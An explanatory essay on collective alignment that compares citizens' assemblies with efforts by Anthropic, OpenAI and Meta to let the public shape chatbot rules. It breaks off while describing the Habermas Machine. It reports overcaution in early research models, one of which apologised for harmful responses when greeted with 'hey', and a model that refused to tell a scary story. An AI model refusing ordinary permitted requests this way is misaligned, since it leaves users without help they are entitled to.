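# Citizens' assemblies, AI tools and collective alignment: can AI strengthen public control over how AI behaves?

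## Citizens' assemblies and how AI models are given rules

Collective alignment is the attempt to make an AI system's behaviour answer to the views of a public, as well as to the company that built it and the person using it. The developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude now mostly decide for themselves what a model should refuse, whose instructions it should put first and how it should handle contested subjects. Many proposals for changing this borrow from the citizens' assembly, a body of people chosen by lottery who learn about an issue, deliberate and make recommendations. The proposals combine a procedure for turning the views of a group of strangers into a text with a separately developed procedure for making a model follow a text.

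### From a lottery to a list of recommendations

British Columbia held the first citizens' assembly in 2004, on electoral reform, a subject in which sitting politicians have a stake. Organisers usually begin by choosing members through a two-stage lottery, or sortition. Česnulaitytė describes the process in *Models of representative deliberative processes*, written for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that collects data on the method. Organisers post about 10,000 to 20,000 invitations to randomly chosen people, then draw again from those who accept, balancing the group on traits such as age, sex and region. The second draw corrects imbalances in these traits, but it can't correct for the fact that everyone in the pool accepted an invitation that most people ignore. Researchers use the term "minipublic" for any small group chosen to mirror a population and deliberate.

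The members then spend several weekends learning about the issue from experts, interest groups and people it affects, and they can usually ask for more witnesses. Afterwards they discuss it in small groups, where trained facilitators try to give everyone a turn. Finally, they vote on recommendations, most often by majority, and a minority report may record the views that lost. A public authority receives the recommendations and replies to them, but it might not act on them.

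Ireland's Citizens' Assembly on Drugs Use went through all of this in 2023. Both houses of the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas, resolved to set it up and asked it how the state could reduce the harm that illicit drugs do. According to the research library drugsandalcohol.ie, organisers invited 20,000 randomly selected households, and members had to be adult residents but did not have to be Irish citizens. The Citizens' Assembly lists 99 members of the public and an independent chair, who met six times between April and October. They heard 130 speakers and panellists and received 800 public submissions, according to The Irish Times' *Decriminalising illicit drugs for personal use recommended by citizens assembly* (2024). One witness, the chief medical officer, argued that legalisation would normalise drug use and increase its harms. The newspaper also reports 250 hours of deliberation, which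 presumably adds together the time of tables that talked in parallel, since six weekends don't contain 250 working hours. The members made 36 recommendations. The Citizens' Assembly's own summary (2023) centres on a "comprehensive health-led response", including decriminalisation for people found with drugs for personal use.

The voting did not go entirely smoothly. On cannabis, 36 members, almost half of those present, backed legalisation and regulation, but the next day one member said there appeared to have been "some confusion" about the procedure, according to The Irish Times' *Funding to residential drug treatment should increase as alternative to custody* (2023). One member's remark doesn't show that the result was wrong, but it suggests that aggregation, the step that turns many people's views into one statement or decision, can cause trouble among a hundred people even without software.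 Human facilitators aren't neutral either. Christian Bilhac, a French senator who reviewed the citizens' conventions run by France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), noted in *La participation citoyenne au Conseil économique, social et environnemental (CESE)* (2023) that few people question the facilitators' role, though facilitators can influence the direction of the final decision and help to write the report.

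A deliberative poll, which James Fishkin developed at Stanford University in 1988, has the same elements as a citizens' assembly, but participants answer surveys instead of writing a common text. Organisers survey a random sample, brief the participants, have them question experts and discuss the issue in small moderated groups, and then survey them again to compare the percentages before and after. In 2017 the South Korean government brought together 471 people for three days to consider whether work on two unfinished nuclear reactors should resume. They favoured resuming, and the government complied. The method works well for a yes-or-no question like this. For a question such as how a chatbot should answer someone who describes suicidal thoughts, a poll would show how opinion moved among the options on the questionnaire, but somebody else would still have to write the rule.

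### What an assembly costs

Counts of citizens' assemblies vary widely because people define the term differently. DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes the method, puts the number at over 600 in its *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, but that includes shorter juries, panels and councils. Česnulaitytė's stricter classification, with data up to late 2019, includes six. Those six averaged 90 members and 18.8 days of meetings over 47 weeks. Shorter formats lower the overall average considerably. Across all the deliberative processes in the OECD's collection, Chwalisz reports an average of 3.7 days of meetings over 6.6 weeks. The deliberative polls among them averaged 226 people and 1.6 days.

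On money, Česnulaitytė, in *Key trends*, gives an average of €1,822,775 for a citizens' assembly and €66,579 for a citizens' jury, which takes about 34 people through the same steps in four days. She has no figure for deliberative polls. The assembly average is thin. Ireland isn't on the list of countries that supplied costs, so it seems to rest on a few Canadian cases. Individual national assemblies do land in the same region, though:

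| Assembly | Members | Official cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 2016–2018 (five subjects, abortion among them) | 100 | €2,049,099 |
| Ireland, drugs use, 2023 | 99 and a chair | €1,642,056 |
| France, end of life, 2022–2023 | 184 | €4.7 million (estimate) |

The Irish totals come from the prime minister's answer to a deputy, in the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (2025). The French estimate is Bilhac's, and Vie publique's *Fin de vie* (2023) gives the size of that convention and its length, 27 days over nine sessions. Dividing cost by membership gives about €16,600 per member for the Irish drugs assembly and about €25,500 for the French convention. Facilitation took a third of the French budget, and looking after the participants, including their travel and lodging, took another €1.5 million. Much of this spending grows with every person added, so expanding an assembly from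 a hundred members to a hundred thousand would add far more than the cost of a larger venue.

Bilhac wanted future conventions held to five or six sessions, but later ones have been longer. A CESE convention on how children's time is organised brought 140 people together for seven weekends between June and November 2025, according to CESE's *Bien-être, droits et organisation des temps des enfants* (2025). Another, on the public finances, is scheduled to bring 150 people together for seven sessions from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Libnanews' *Finances publiques* (2026). Political support is less steady elsewhere. Geneva cancelled an assembly shortly before it was due to start in 2026, after a majority in the cantonal parliament objected that its mandate was vague and its funding had not been handled openly enough, according to Swissinfo's *Are citizens’ assemblies on the decline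 in an era of eroding democracy?*

The main reason people give for using AI is scale. Rose (2026) argues in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that AI makes it possible to gather and combine public opinion "at a scale previously impossible". In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) compare assemblies, which can take months and cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, with their own online process, which involved more than 1,500 Americans over two weeks and cost around $10,000.

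That comparison should take into account how much time each participant gave. Ten thousand dollars over 1,500 people is under $7 each, and participants earned $12 to $15 an hour, so the average participant can hardly have given much more than half an hour. A member of the French convention gave 27 days. The cheaper process consults many people, who learn a little along the way, while the more expensive one gives a small number of people time to change their minds. Whether software can make that kind of deliberation possible for large numbers of people still has to be tested. The British think tank Demos is running a €1 million trial of this, described in its *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*. In the first phase, over 1,200 residents of the London borough of Camden answered a question about social care, and 41 of them went on to deliberate in three online sessions. So far, only the small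 group has deliberated, much as in an ordinary assembly that invites public submissions.

### How a developer gives a model rules

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. At that stage it can continue almost any document, polite or abusive, and has no consistent way of behaving. Developers then train it further to shape its behaviour.

In the older method, human feedback, people see two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developer uses thousands of these choices to train a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer, then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score well. The rules are partly in the instructions to the raters and partly in the raters' own judgement, so an outsider has no single text to read or dispute.

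Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, introduced an alternative in 2022 called Constitutional AI, which trains a model on judgments made against a written list of principles, the constitution. A model produces an answer, criticizes it using one of the principles, and revises it, and the developer trains on the revisions. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better, and these picks replace the human raters' marks. This was a large change for collective alignment because a developer can, in principle, replace its own principles with ones written by the public and keep the rest of the training process the same. Anthropic later tried this in a project named Collective Constitutional AI.

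Developers also publish longer documents on how a model should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic still calls its own a constitution. Much of the text in these documents deals with conflicts between instructions. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, a blog essay from early 2025, gives the example of a customer-service bot that Pepsi builds on an OpenAI model. The spec comes first, so Pepsi can't have the bot write erotica. Pepsi comes second and can limit the bot to Pepsi-related topics. The customer comes last and chooses which Pepsi question to ask. Whoever writes the spec therefore decides what everyone below may do, which is why the essay argues that the spec deserves far more attention than it gets.

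The name of OpenAI's training method "deliberative alignment" refers to a model's reasoning about rules that OpenAI wrote, not to deliberation by the public. OpenAI sets out these rules in a specification and collects prompts that fall in morally grey areas. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, is given the specification and works through each prompt. Another model selects the best of these written reflections, and OpenAI trains the final model on them so that it tends to reason about the specification before it answers.

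### From people to behaviour

Joined end to end, the two procedures form a chain: people, their views, an aggregate of those views, a text, a trained model, and the model's behaviour with users. Konya and colleagues' work on how AI assistants should handle requests for medical advice covers the first four links in unusual detail.

They recruited a few hundred people, balanced against the US census, who read about the issue, wrote answers to open questions and voted on one another's answers. With so many answers each person could vote on only a few, so software estimated the missing votes. A ranking method then looked for answers that "bridge" groups. If $a_g(r)$ is the share of group $g$ that agrees with answer $r$, the bridging score of the answer is

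$$B(r) = \min_g a_g(r),$$

the agreement it gets in whichever group likes it least. Suppose one answer wins 90% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans, and another wins 65% and 62%. The second ranks higher, 62 against 40, though (with groups of equal size) the first has slightly more support overall. GPT-4, at the time OpenAI's leading model, turned the top answers into draft clauses. The facilitators chose among the clauses by hand, experts revised them, a second group of participants commented, and about 1,000 further people voted on the finished policy. Across the three subjects that the team tried, between 75% and 81% supported the result. The process ends there, with a text and a measure of support for it; training a model on the text is a separate job.

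Fidelity to participants means how accurately the aggregate reflects what the people taking part think, minorities included, and it can fail at any stage between collecting their views and writing the text. Each run of the process gathered around 5,000 written responses and nearly 100,000 votes, so an average response received perhaps twenty real votes, and the agreement figure for any one demographic group must depend heavily on the software's estimates. Using the minimum agreement across groups also affects whose views count. It protects the groups the organisers thought to measure, but not minorities that cut across those categories, and it pushes out proposals that many people care about if one group dislikes them. A language model, the facilitators and the experts then all influence the wording. The final vote is a real but fairly blunt check on all of this, because people can support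 a policy that leaves out what they most wanted to say.

Fidelity to the text, meaning how closely the trained model's behaviour matches what the text says and was meant to say, can fail after that point. For example, a clause might tell an assistant to send people with serious symptoms to a doctor. A model might do so for every headache, or stop doing so when a user presents the symptoms as part of a short story. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, calls the developers' constitutions "very effective", but he bases this on his view that Anthropic's recent models are arguably its most aligned, not on a clause-by-clause test. The essay on Astral Codex Ten was more cautious about deliberative alignment. It cited a score of about 95% on a benchmark of chat refusals, but considered these the easy part of the problem. That score also came from a developer training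 a model on its own document.

Legitimacy isn't a property of any one link in the process. A confusing ballot or an undisclosed funder can destroy perceived legitimacy, which is people's belief that a process was fair and its result deserves acceptance. Normative legitimacy is the process's actual right to bind people, whatever they believe about it, and it can be missing even when every link works. For example, a developer might choose the question, keep a veto over the answer, and consult only Americans about a product that people also use in Lagos and Jakarta. When the public gets involved also matters. Frazier would have a randomly selected council choose among constitutions but leave the drafting to other people.

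The positions differ on how much of this chain AI can take over, from summarising what people say to bargaining and voting in their place, before the outcome is no longer the public's own decision. They also differ on whether a public's decision, even if a model carries it out faithfully, is the right source of rules for a system that will affect other people too.

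## The public writes the rules and the model is trained on them

The most direct way to give the public control over a chatbot is to let people write its rules and then train it on them. Anthropic tried this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that experiments with public input into AI. In 2025 OpenAI collected judgements from about 1,000 people in 19 countries and used them to revise its Model Spec, although it didn't ask participants to read the document.

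### The case for a text

A written principle is easier to challenge than the thousands of separate choices behind human feedback. If a constitution contains the principle "Choose the response that least invades privacy", a critic can object that the principle would hinder journalists, suggest another wording, and ask for evidence that the model follows it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) also concludes that the public can understand and debate a constitution much more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers.

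More capable models may still need written rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that intelligence alone can't settle which trade-offs to make between values. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people who disagreed about what a model should refuse would have no specific rule to debate, and the model would decide. Publishing the rules also constrains the developer a little, since it then has to make any change explicitly.

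The other half of the case is about who writes the rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the academic paper on the 2023 project, draws on an argument from the philosopher Iason Gabriel. Gabriel thinks designers should look for principles that people widely consider fair, instead of trying to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. People who dislike a particular principle may still accept it if the procedure gave nobody an arbitrary advantage. A text written by the public goes some way towards this. Members of the public wrote and voted for the principle that an AI should be accessible to people with disabilities, for example, and if enough people change their minds, they can run the process again.

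The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* says the organisation chose Constitutional AI because written principles steer a model's behaviour directly. Researchers can therefore train one model on the public's principles and another on the developer's, keep everything else the same, and see what difference the public's principles made.

### Collecting the statements

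Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project first had to decide who counted as the public. According to Anthropic's post on the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, they considered recruiting people through social media advertisements, their own networks, or groups such as Black in AI. They chose Americans as a manageable first step. A survey company recruited a sample of 1,002 adults that matched the US population in age, gender, income and region, but its tools couldn't balance the sample by race.

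To take part, people had to report having talked about generative AI with friends or family in the past month and having read news about it in the past four months. Pilots without this filter had produced confused and off-topic submissions. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But having heard of or used ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than having both discussed generative AI and read about it, so the participants probably resembled Americans who were already following AI more than Americans in general.

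Participants then opened a modified version of Polis, an open-source website where people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. Its best-known use was in Taiwan, where people deliberated on the regulation of Uber (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, *Polis*, 2021). Anthropic's team chose it partly because both organisations had worked with its makers before. Until the launch, the team debated whether to use All Our Ideas, a site that shows people two statements at a time and asks which they prefer.

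The researchers seeded the conversation with 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's own constitution, because people in the pilots hadn't known what a suitable statement looked like. They asked everyone to vote on at least 30 statements before adding any. In the end participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. (The published average is 34, which is what comes out if one divides the votes by the number of statements instead of the number of people.)

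The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements by itself, using criteria fixed beforehand, and removed about three quarters of them, leaving 275. Many of those removed were presumably duplicates, nonsense or abuse, and the moderators rewrote statements where they could. They also removed requests that a constitution can't carry out, such as that the AI should report illegal activity, and one that would have kept people with a criminal record from using AI. That last rule is harsh, but a public might reasonably expect a say in who gets access to AI, and the researchers had asked only how the chatbot should behave.

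The process was closer to a survey in which respondents write the questions than to a citizens' assembly, although Anthropic calls it an "online deliberation process". Participants heard no witnesses, and they contributed statements and votes without discussing them. Huang and colleagues list deliberation between participants as something future versions could add.

### How Polis finds common ground

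The researchers used a score called group-aware consensus, which was a partial defence against majority rule. If they had simply ranked the 275 statements by total support, one large bloc could have filled the constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that the project still involves a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants chose would govern everyone.

Polis first sorts the participants into opinion groups. It puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, where 1 means agree, −1 means disagree and 0 means pass. If a person didn't vote on a statement, Polis fills in the average vote on that statement. It then compresses the table into a two-dimensional map that places people who vote alike close together, and divides the map into two to five clusters. In Anthropic's project it found two groups, with 708 and 386 members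 in the raw data.

For each group $g$ and statement $s$, Polis estimates the probability that a member agrees. The score is the product of these estimates over all the groups:

$$P(g,s)=\frac{\text{agree}+1}{\text{votes}+2},\qquad \mathrm{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g}P(g,s).$$

The extra 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody in a group has voted and keep it from jumping to an extreme after one or two votes. A pass counts as a vote but not as agreement, so it lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

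Suppose that 80 people in group A and 20 people in group B vote on two statements. Statement X has the support of 60 people in A and 5 in B, and statement Y has the support of 48 in A and 12 in B. Then

$$\mathrm{GAC}(X)=\frac{61}{82}\times\frac{6}{22}\approx 0.20,\qquad \mathrm{GAC}(Y)=\frac{49}{82}\times\frac{13}{22}\approx 0.35.$$

X has more supporters overall, 65 to Y's 60, but Y scores much higher because about 60% of each group supports it. The designers of Polis intend this. *Group Informed Consensus*, by The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind the software, explains that even a small group can keep a statement from scoring well if its members unite against it.

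A united small group can also push a statement's score up. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, imagine a population split 70 to 30 and a statement that 60% of the whole population supports. Leaving out the smoothing, 60% support in each group gives a score of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If instead everyone in the small group agrees but only three sevenths of the large group does, total support is still 60%, but the score rises to 0.43, even though most of the large group no longer agrees. This happens because multiplying the rates amounts to counting pairs of supporters from different groups. With 100 people, the first arrangement has 42 supporters in the large group and 18 in the small one, which makes 756 pairs, while the second has 30 in each, which makes 900. The minimum rule that Konya and colleagues used for their medical-advice policy would have scored the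 first arrangement higher.

Blair and colleagues mainly object that both methods depend on a single way of dividing people up. Two people can vote together on free speech and against each other on whether an AI should be obedient, and one map with two clusters can't show both patterns. The Computational Democracy Project also warns that scores can change significantly with the choice of groups. To score a statement, Blair and colleagues would instead use each of the other statements in turn to split the participants into those who approve of it and those who don't, measure support for the statement being scored on both sides, and average the results. In their experiments this was considerably more robust to missing votes than Polis's method. Missing votes were a serious problem in Anthropic's project, where each person voted on about 38 statements and 275 survived moderation. Polis must have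 filled at least six in seven cells of the final table with averages before grouping the participants.

### Turning statements into a constitution

The researchers went down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They matched it because they worried that a text of a very different length or density might cause trouble in training. The number of public ideas included was therefore set by the developer's document.

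The cut-off was a score of 0.723. With two groups, a statement reaches that score if about 85% of each group agrees with it. The median statement scored 0.70, only slightly below the cut-off. Participants mostly agreed about how a chatbot should behave, and Huang and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that public input could overcome partisan divisions.

But the high bar also left the public's constitution without rules on certain divisive questions. Some rejected statements, such as "AI should have emotion" and "AI should be an ordained minister", had little support anywhere. Others failed because the two opinion groups disagreed about them, including one that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights and one that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. If a user asks whether a city should be able to force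 a family out of its home to build a hospital, the chatbot will still answer, but its answer will depend on whatever else shaped the model.

Three of the researchers then merged overlapping statements, for example combining separate statements about racism, sexism and discrimination into one principle. Anthropic says it isn't sure that removing duplicates was right, because keeping them would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better. After merging, an idea that ten people had thought of independently had the same weight as one that only one person had thought of. The researchers also had no measure of how much people cared about each principle.

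Finally, the researchers had to rewrite the participants' statements. Constitutional AI uses principles to choose between two answers, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The researchers tried to change as little as possible, but this format turns prohibitions into comparisons. Participants wrote that AI should never control humans, and the constitution asks for the response that is "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans". When both answers are bad, the grading model still has to reward one of them. Anthropic considered a template that quoted each statement unaltered and asked which answer was more consistent with it, but decided against it to stay close to a style it knew worked.

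The result has 75 principles, against 58 in Anthropic's text, and the two share roughly half their concepts. The public's version puts more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often describes what a model should do than what it should avoid. Its principles, drawn from a thousand people, are also uneven and sometimes conflict. One is to choose the response that is "most acceptable", and another is to choose the one with "the least jealousy towards humans". Under one principle, the model should prefer answers that go along with the conversation "without filter", while under several others it should hold back hate speech, extreme beliefs and unlawful advice. Huang and colleagues didn't set priorities among the principles, which left the model to handle the conflicts.

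The American public's constitution has no equivalent of the four principles in Anthropic's about not offending people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures. The researchers had included a seed statement about respect for non-Western perspectives. The public also wrote only a handful of principles on such matters as an AI's desire for power, its self-preservation and the risk it poses to humanity, while Anthropic's constitution devotes its last fifteen to them. Neither difference shows that the public was wrong, but people outside the United States had no vote on how the AI should treat other cultures, and most participants had probably never heard the arguments for the principles about power and risk.

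### What changed in the model

Anthropic trained two models with the same data, settings and random seeds, so that only the constitution differed. Both were the size of Claude Instant, a smaller model that let the team work quickly and stay within its computing budget. At the time, Claude itself still used a constitution that Anthropic employees had curated.

The first versions were so cautious that they were useless. One answered the message "hey" by apologising for its previous inappropriate and harmful responses. Anthropic found that the training data rewarded harmlessness far more than helpfulness, and it sensibly reduced the weight of the harmlessness data until human evaluations improved. But a chatbot's level of caution is among the things people complain about most, and here it depended partly on a setting that was in neither constitution and that the public had no say over.

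Participants also never saw the decision about which prompts to use in training. The grading model applies the principles to answers to a set of prompts, and Anthropic used the same set for both models. If few of those prompts involve a disabled user, a principle about accessibility will seldom apply. Anthropic now thinks that using the same prompts for both models was "likely a mistake", which it noticed too late to correct.

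On the standard tests, the two models came out very close:

| Test | Model trained on the public's text | Model trained on Anthropic's text |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge in many subjects) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Elo scores, which come from chess, turn the results of head-to-head comparisons into points. A 22-point lead means that raters would prefer the stronger model about 53 times in 100, so Anthropic's text had a very slight advantage on harmlessness. Huang and colleagues call this difference only just statistically significant, and Anthropic's earlier post had reported no significant difference. (Their table labels the row "Harmfulness", which would reverse its meaning, but their discussion treats a higher score as better.)

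The clearest benefit appeared on BBQ, a test that gives a model too little information to answer a question and checks whether it falls back on a stereotype. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, with the largest improvements for disability and physical appearance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the public's emphasis on accessibility explains the improvement for disability. That may well be right, but no principle in the public's text mentions physical appearance, so the text's general insistence on impartiality perhaps also helped reduce bias.

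They also compared the models' answers to opinion polls with the answers of Americans of different political views. Both models' answers were closer to those of liberals than those of conservatives. The public's model was 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to every group than the other model was, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. Americans can consistently want a chatbot that avoids giving political opinions, even if that makes its answers less like their own.

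Individual replies show more clearly what the constitution did. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, which fits the public's preference for facts, while the other model said it had no view. The public's model also refused to tell a scary story about death. The researchers connect this to a principle that asks for the response that is "least scary", though the people who voted for it were presumably thinking of threatening AI rather than fiction. Asked whether it could learn new things, the public's model replied "Absolutely!" and talked about getting smarter, while the other model answered more accurately that its abilities came from its initial training. In this case, the public's principle about learning from mistakes seems to have outweighed its preference for truthful answers.

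Huang and colleagues picked such prompts to bring out differences, so the prompts don't show how often the model followed the constitution, and the team had no direct measure of that. The project does show that a developer can replace its own constitution with one written by members of the public without making a small model noticeably less capable. It is much weaker evidence that those people got the behaviour they had asked for. Anthropic doubts its team could have trained the models without working closely with the inventors of Constitutional AI, so for now an independent public body would probably need a developer's cooperation.

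### OpenAI asks about answers instead of rules

Almost everyone can agree that a chatbot should be fair and still disagree about whether a given answer was fair. To address this problem, Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise that began with such examples.

OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people, roughly a third of them in the United States and the others in countries including Mexico, South Africa, India and Kenya. They had to be able to read English but could write in their own language. OpenAI chose prompts whose best answer might be a matter of opinion, and gave each person between 5 and 20 of them. For each prompt, participants saw four answers, three written by a model to represent different views and one from GPT-4o, which OpenAI already offered to the public. They ranked the answers,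 explained their ranking, scored a list of criteria and added criteria of their own.

OpenAI then instructed a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, to rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

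The 80% figure is hard to interpret. If it counts pairs of answers that the model and the participants ranked in the same order, guessing would give 50%. OpenAI also warns that the ranker was previously trained on human preference data, and that this probably affects how it interprets the Spec. A model trained this way might match the participants fairly well without reading the Spec. Running the same model without the Spec would help show how much of the agreement depends on it. Until someone does that, the 80% shows that an OpenAI model and the participants have similar preferences, but it is only weak evidence that the participants endorse what OpenAI wrote.

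OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into proposals. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed in one conversation that participants would want the model to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But OpenAI expects the second method to work less well as the number of participants grows, because a researcher can't read a million people's explanations.

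OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some of the proposals, deferred some and rejected others. One adopted change clarified what political discussion the Spec permits, according to a summary on the website LLMBase. The summary also reports that participants gave substantial support to letting the model write more tailored political content, which OpenAI rejected because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI deferred until it had done more research and product development.

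OpenAI has a good reason for the political refusal. Participants compared four answers to one prompt at a time, and it is difficult to judge the effects of a campaign sending ten million tailored messages by looking at one. OpenAI acknowledges that its study didn't ask people to weigh such effects. Members of a citizens' assembly would have heard the argument about mass persuasion from a witness and could have decided for themselves whether it outweighed the benefits. Because OpenAI collected quick individual judgements instead, it had to correct them with its own.

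Participants also had a less direct role in writing the rules than in Anthropic's project. They supplied rankings and reasons, but a researcher or a model wrote the proposed rules, and OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI lists this as a limitation, along with the concern that a highly automated process may not provide enough legitimacy. It also says that changes higher in the Spec's hierarchy are less likely to succeed, so the public has the most influence over defaults that users could often change anyway.

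OpenAI has since described CoVal, a dataset of participant-written criteria for good answers. OpenAI stresses that these criteria represent the participants' views, not its own. The data at least let outsiders check how well a model meets the criteria, whether or not OpenAI ever adds them to the Spec.

### Other assemblies and Meta's forums

The Collective Intelligence Project uses the name "alignment assembly" for any process that brings together a diverse group to discuss what they want from AI. According to OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, the project's first pilot with the company, in June 2023, asked members of the US public to rank the risks of AI by priority in a wiki survey, to which respondents can add items. The partners intended the list to influence how developers test models and decide whether to release them, neither of which a chatbot's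 constitution covers.

In the same year, OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and funded them to test democratic methods for setting AI's rules, according to its *Collective Alignment*. Some work from this period moved away from lists of rules. The "moral graph", for example, records the values behind people's answers and which of those values people consider wiser. OpenAI then ran its own pilots, in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* attributes some changes in the document to these pilots but acknowledges that they didn't yet reflect broad perspectives.

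Meta has come closer to a real minipublic with its Community Forums, deliberative polls that it organises with Fishkin's group at Stanford. The 2023 forum on generative AI brought together roughly 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss in small online groups how chatbots should behave. It showed Meta what people in those countries thought after deliberation but, like any deliberative poll, produced no text to train a model on.

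### Who has the last word

The exercises differ in what they asked of people, but a company kept the final decision in each of them.

| Exercise | Who took part | Did they deliberate? | What they produced | Was a model trained on it? | Who had the last word? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 US adults who followed AI news | No, they wrote statements and voted | A constitution of 75 principles | Yes, a small research model | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project |
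| Alignment assembly on risks, June 2023 | Members of the US public | Only through a wiki survey | A ranked list of risks | No | OpenAI |
| Meta's Community Forum on generative AI, 2023 | About 1,500 people in four countries | Yes, in small online groups | Survey results before and after discussion | No | Meta |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | No, each person judged answers alone | Rankings, reasons and criteria | Indirectly, through changes to the Model Spec | OpenAI's internal reviewers |

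People properly deliberated in only one of these exercises, and it produced no rules. The only whole constitution came from an exercise without deliberation. A developer could combine deliberation with rule-writing by asking a citizens' assembly to draft principles over several weekends and then training a model on them, perhaps for about what the Irish assemblies cost.

In its March 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI says it is investing in collective alignment and similar mechanisms to "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. It says it has made many changes in response to public feedback, which it receives through forms, published criticism and efforts to collect democratic input. It has also released the Spec under an open licence and names humans, not the model, as the document's main audience. These are advantages for anyone who wants to dispute a rule.

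The procedure for changing a rule is internal, however. Anyone who works at OpenAI can propose an amendment, and a group from teams such as research, product, safety and legal approves the final version. Public feedback is one of four regular sources of changes, along with problems that staff discover, revisions of company policy, and new products. OpenAI does not describe any vote or level of public objection that would oblige it to amend a rule. The Spec's order of authority includes OpenAI, developers and users, but not the public. In 2026, OpenAI lets the public comment on rules but not decide them, a difference that a framework called Democracy Levels tries to grade.

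## AI helps people find agreement, and people decide

Members of the public have to work out among themselves what they want before they can tell a developer, but the exercises that Anthropic and OpenAI ran mostly gave them no chance to do so. Some researchers think AI could make discussion practical for thousands of people while leaving every judgment to them. In *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue that language models should help citizens understand an issue, put a position into words and find out what others think, but shouldn't reach conclusions for them.

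Their argument is partly about cost. Every extra table at an ordinary assembly needs another facilitator, while sorting another thousand comments with a language model takes only computing time. Enríquez and colleagues say the price of that computing, for work of the same quality, has fallen roughly tenfold a year.

### Where the tools come in

AI tools can enter an assembly at several points, and each replaces something different.

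| Stage | What the tool does | What it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | Answers members' questions from a fixed set of documents | Some of the questions they would put to experts or staff |
| Translation | Translates speech and text, or puts it in plainer language | Interpreters or, where nobody can pay for them, the exclusion of people who need one |
| Facilitation | Keeps time, prompts quiet members, flags insults | A trained facilitator at each table |
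| Summary | Groups thousands of comments and shows where people agree | Staff who read and sort the comments |
| Drafting | Writes statements for members to accept, criticise or reject | Drafting by the members, or by facilitators for them |

Using AI for translation doesn't reduce the members' role. A summary tool has more influence, because most people will read only what it selects. A drafting tool has even more, because members often find out whether they agree by arguing over the wording.

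Enríquez and colleagues distinguish between two uses of a tool. It can *discover* a consensus by finding a position that somebody has already written and showing that many others share it, or it can *generate* one by writing a new statement. They favour discovery and say that generation risks substituting for deliberation. Some of the experiments they cite clearly avoid this risk. In one, a model suggested politer wording to people arguing about politics, which improved mutual understanding without changing anyone's policy views. In another, a model only asked people to set out the arguments for their own position, which made their positions less extreme.

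The Habermas Machine is a much more ambitious tool, and it writes the statements itself.

### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, describe the Habermas Machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024). It is an AI mediator that drafts group statements from people's views for those people to judge. The researchers modelled it on human mediators who talk to each party privately and then propose something that all of them might accept. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

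A group of about five people considers a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, in a round that lasts about 15 minutes:

1. Each person spends five minutes writing an opinion in private. The average length was 65 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes a set of candidate group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, based on what that person wrote.
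4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the statements that do best go to the group.
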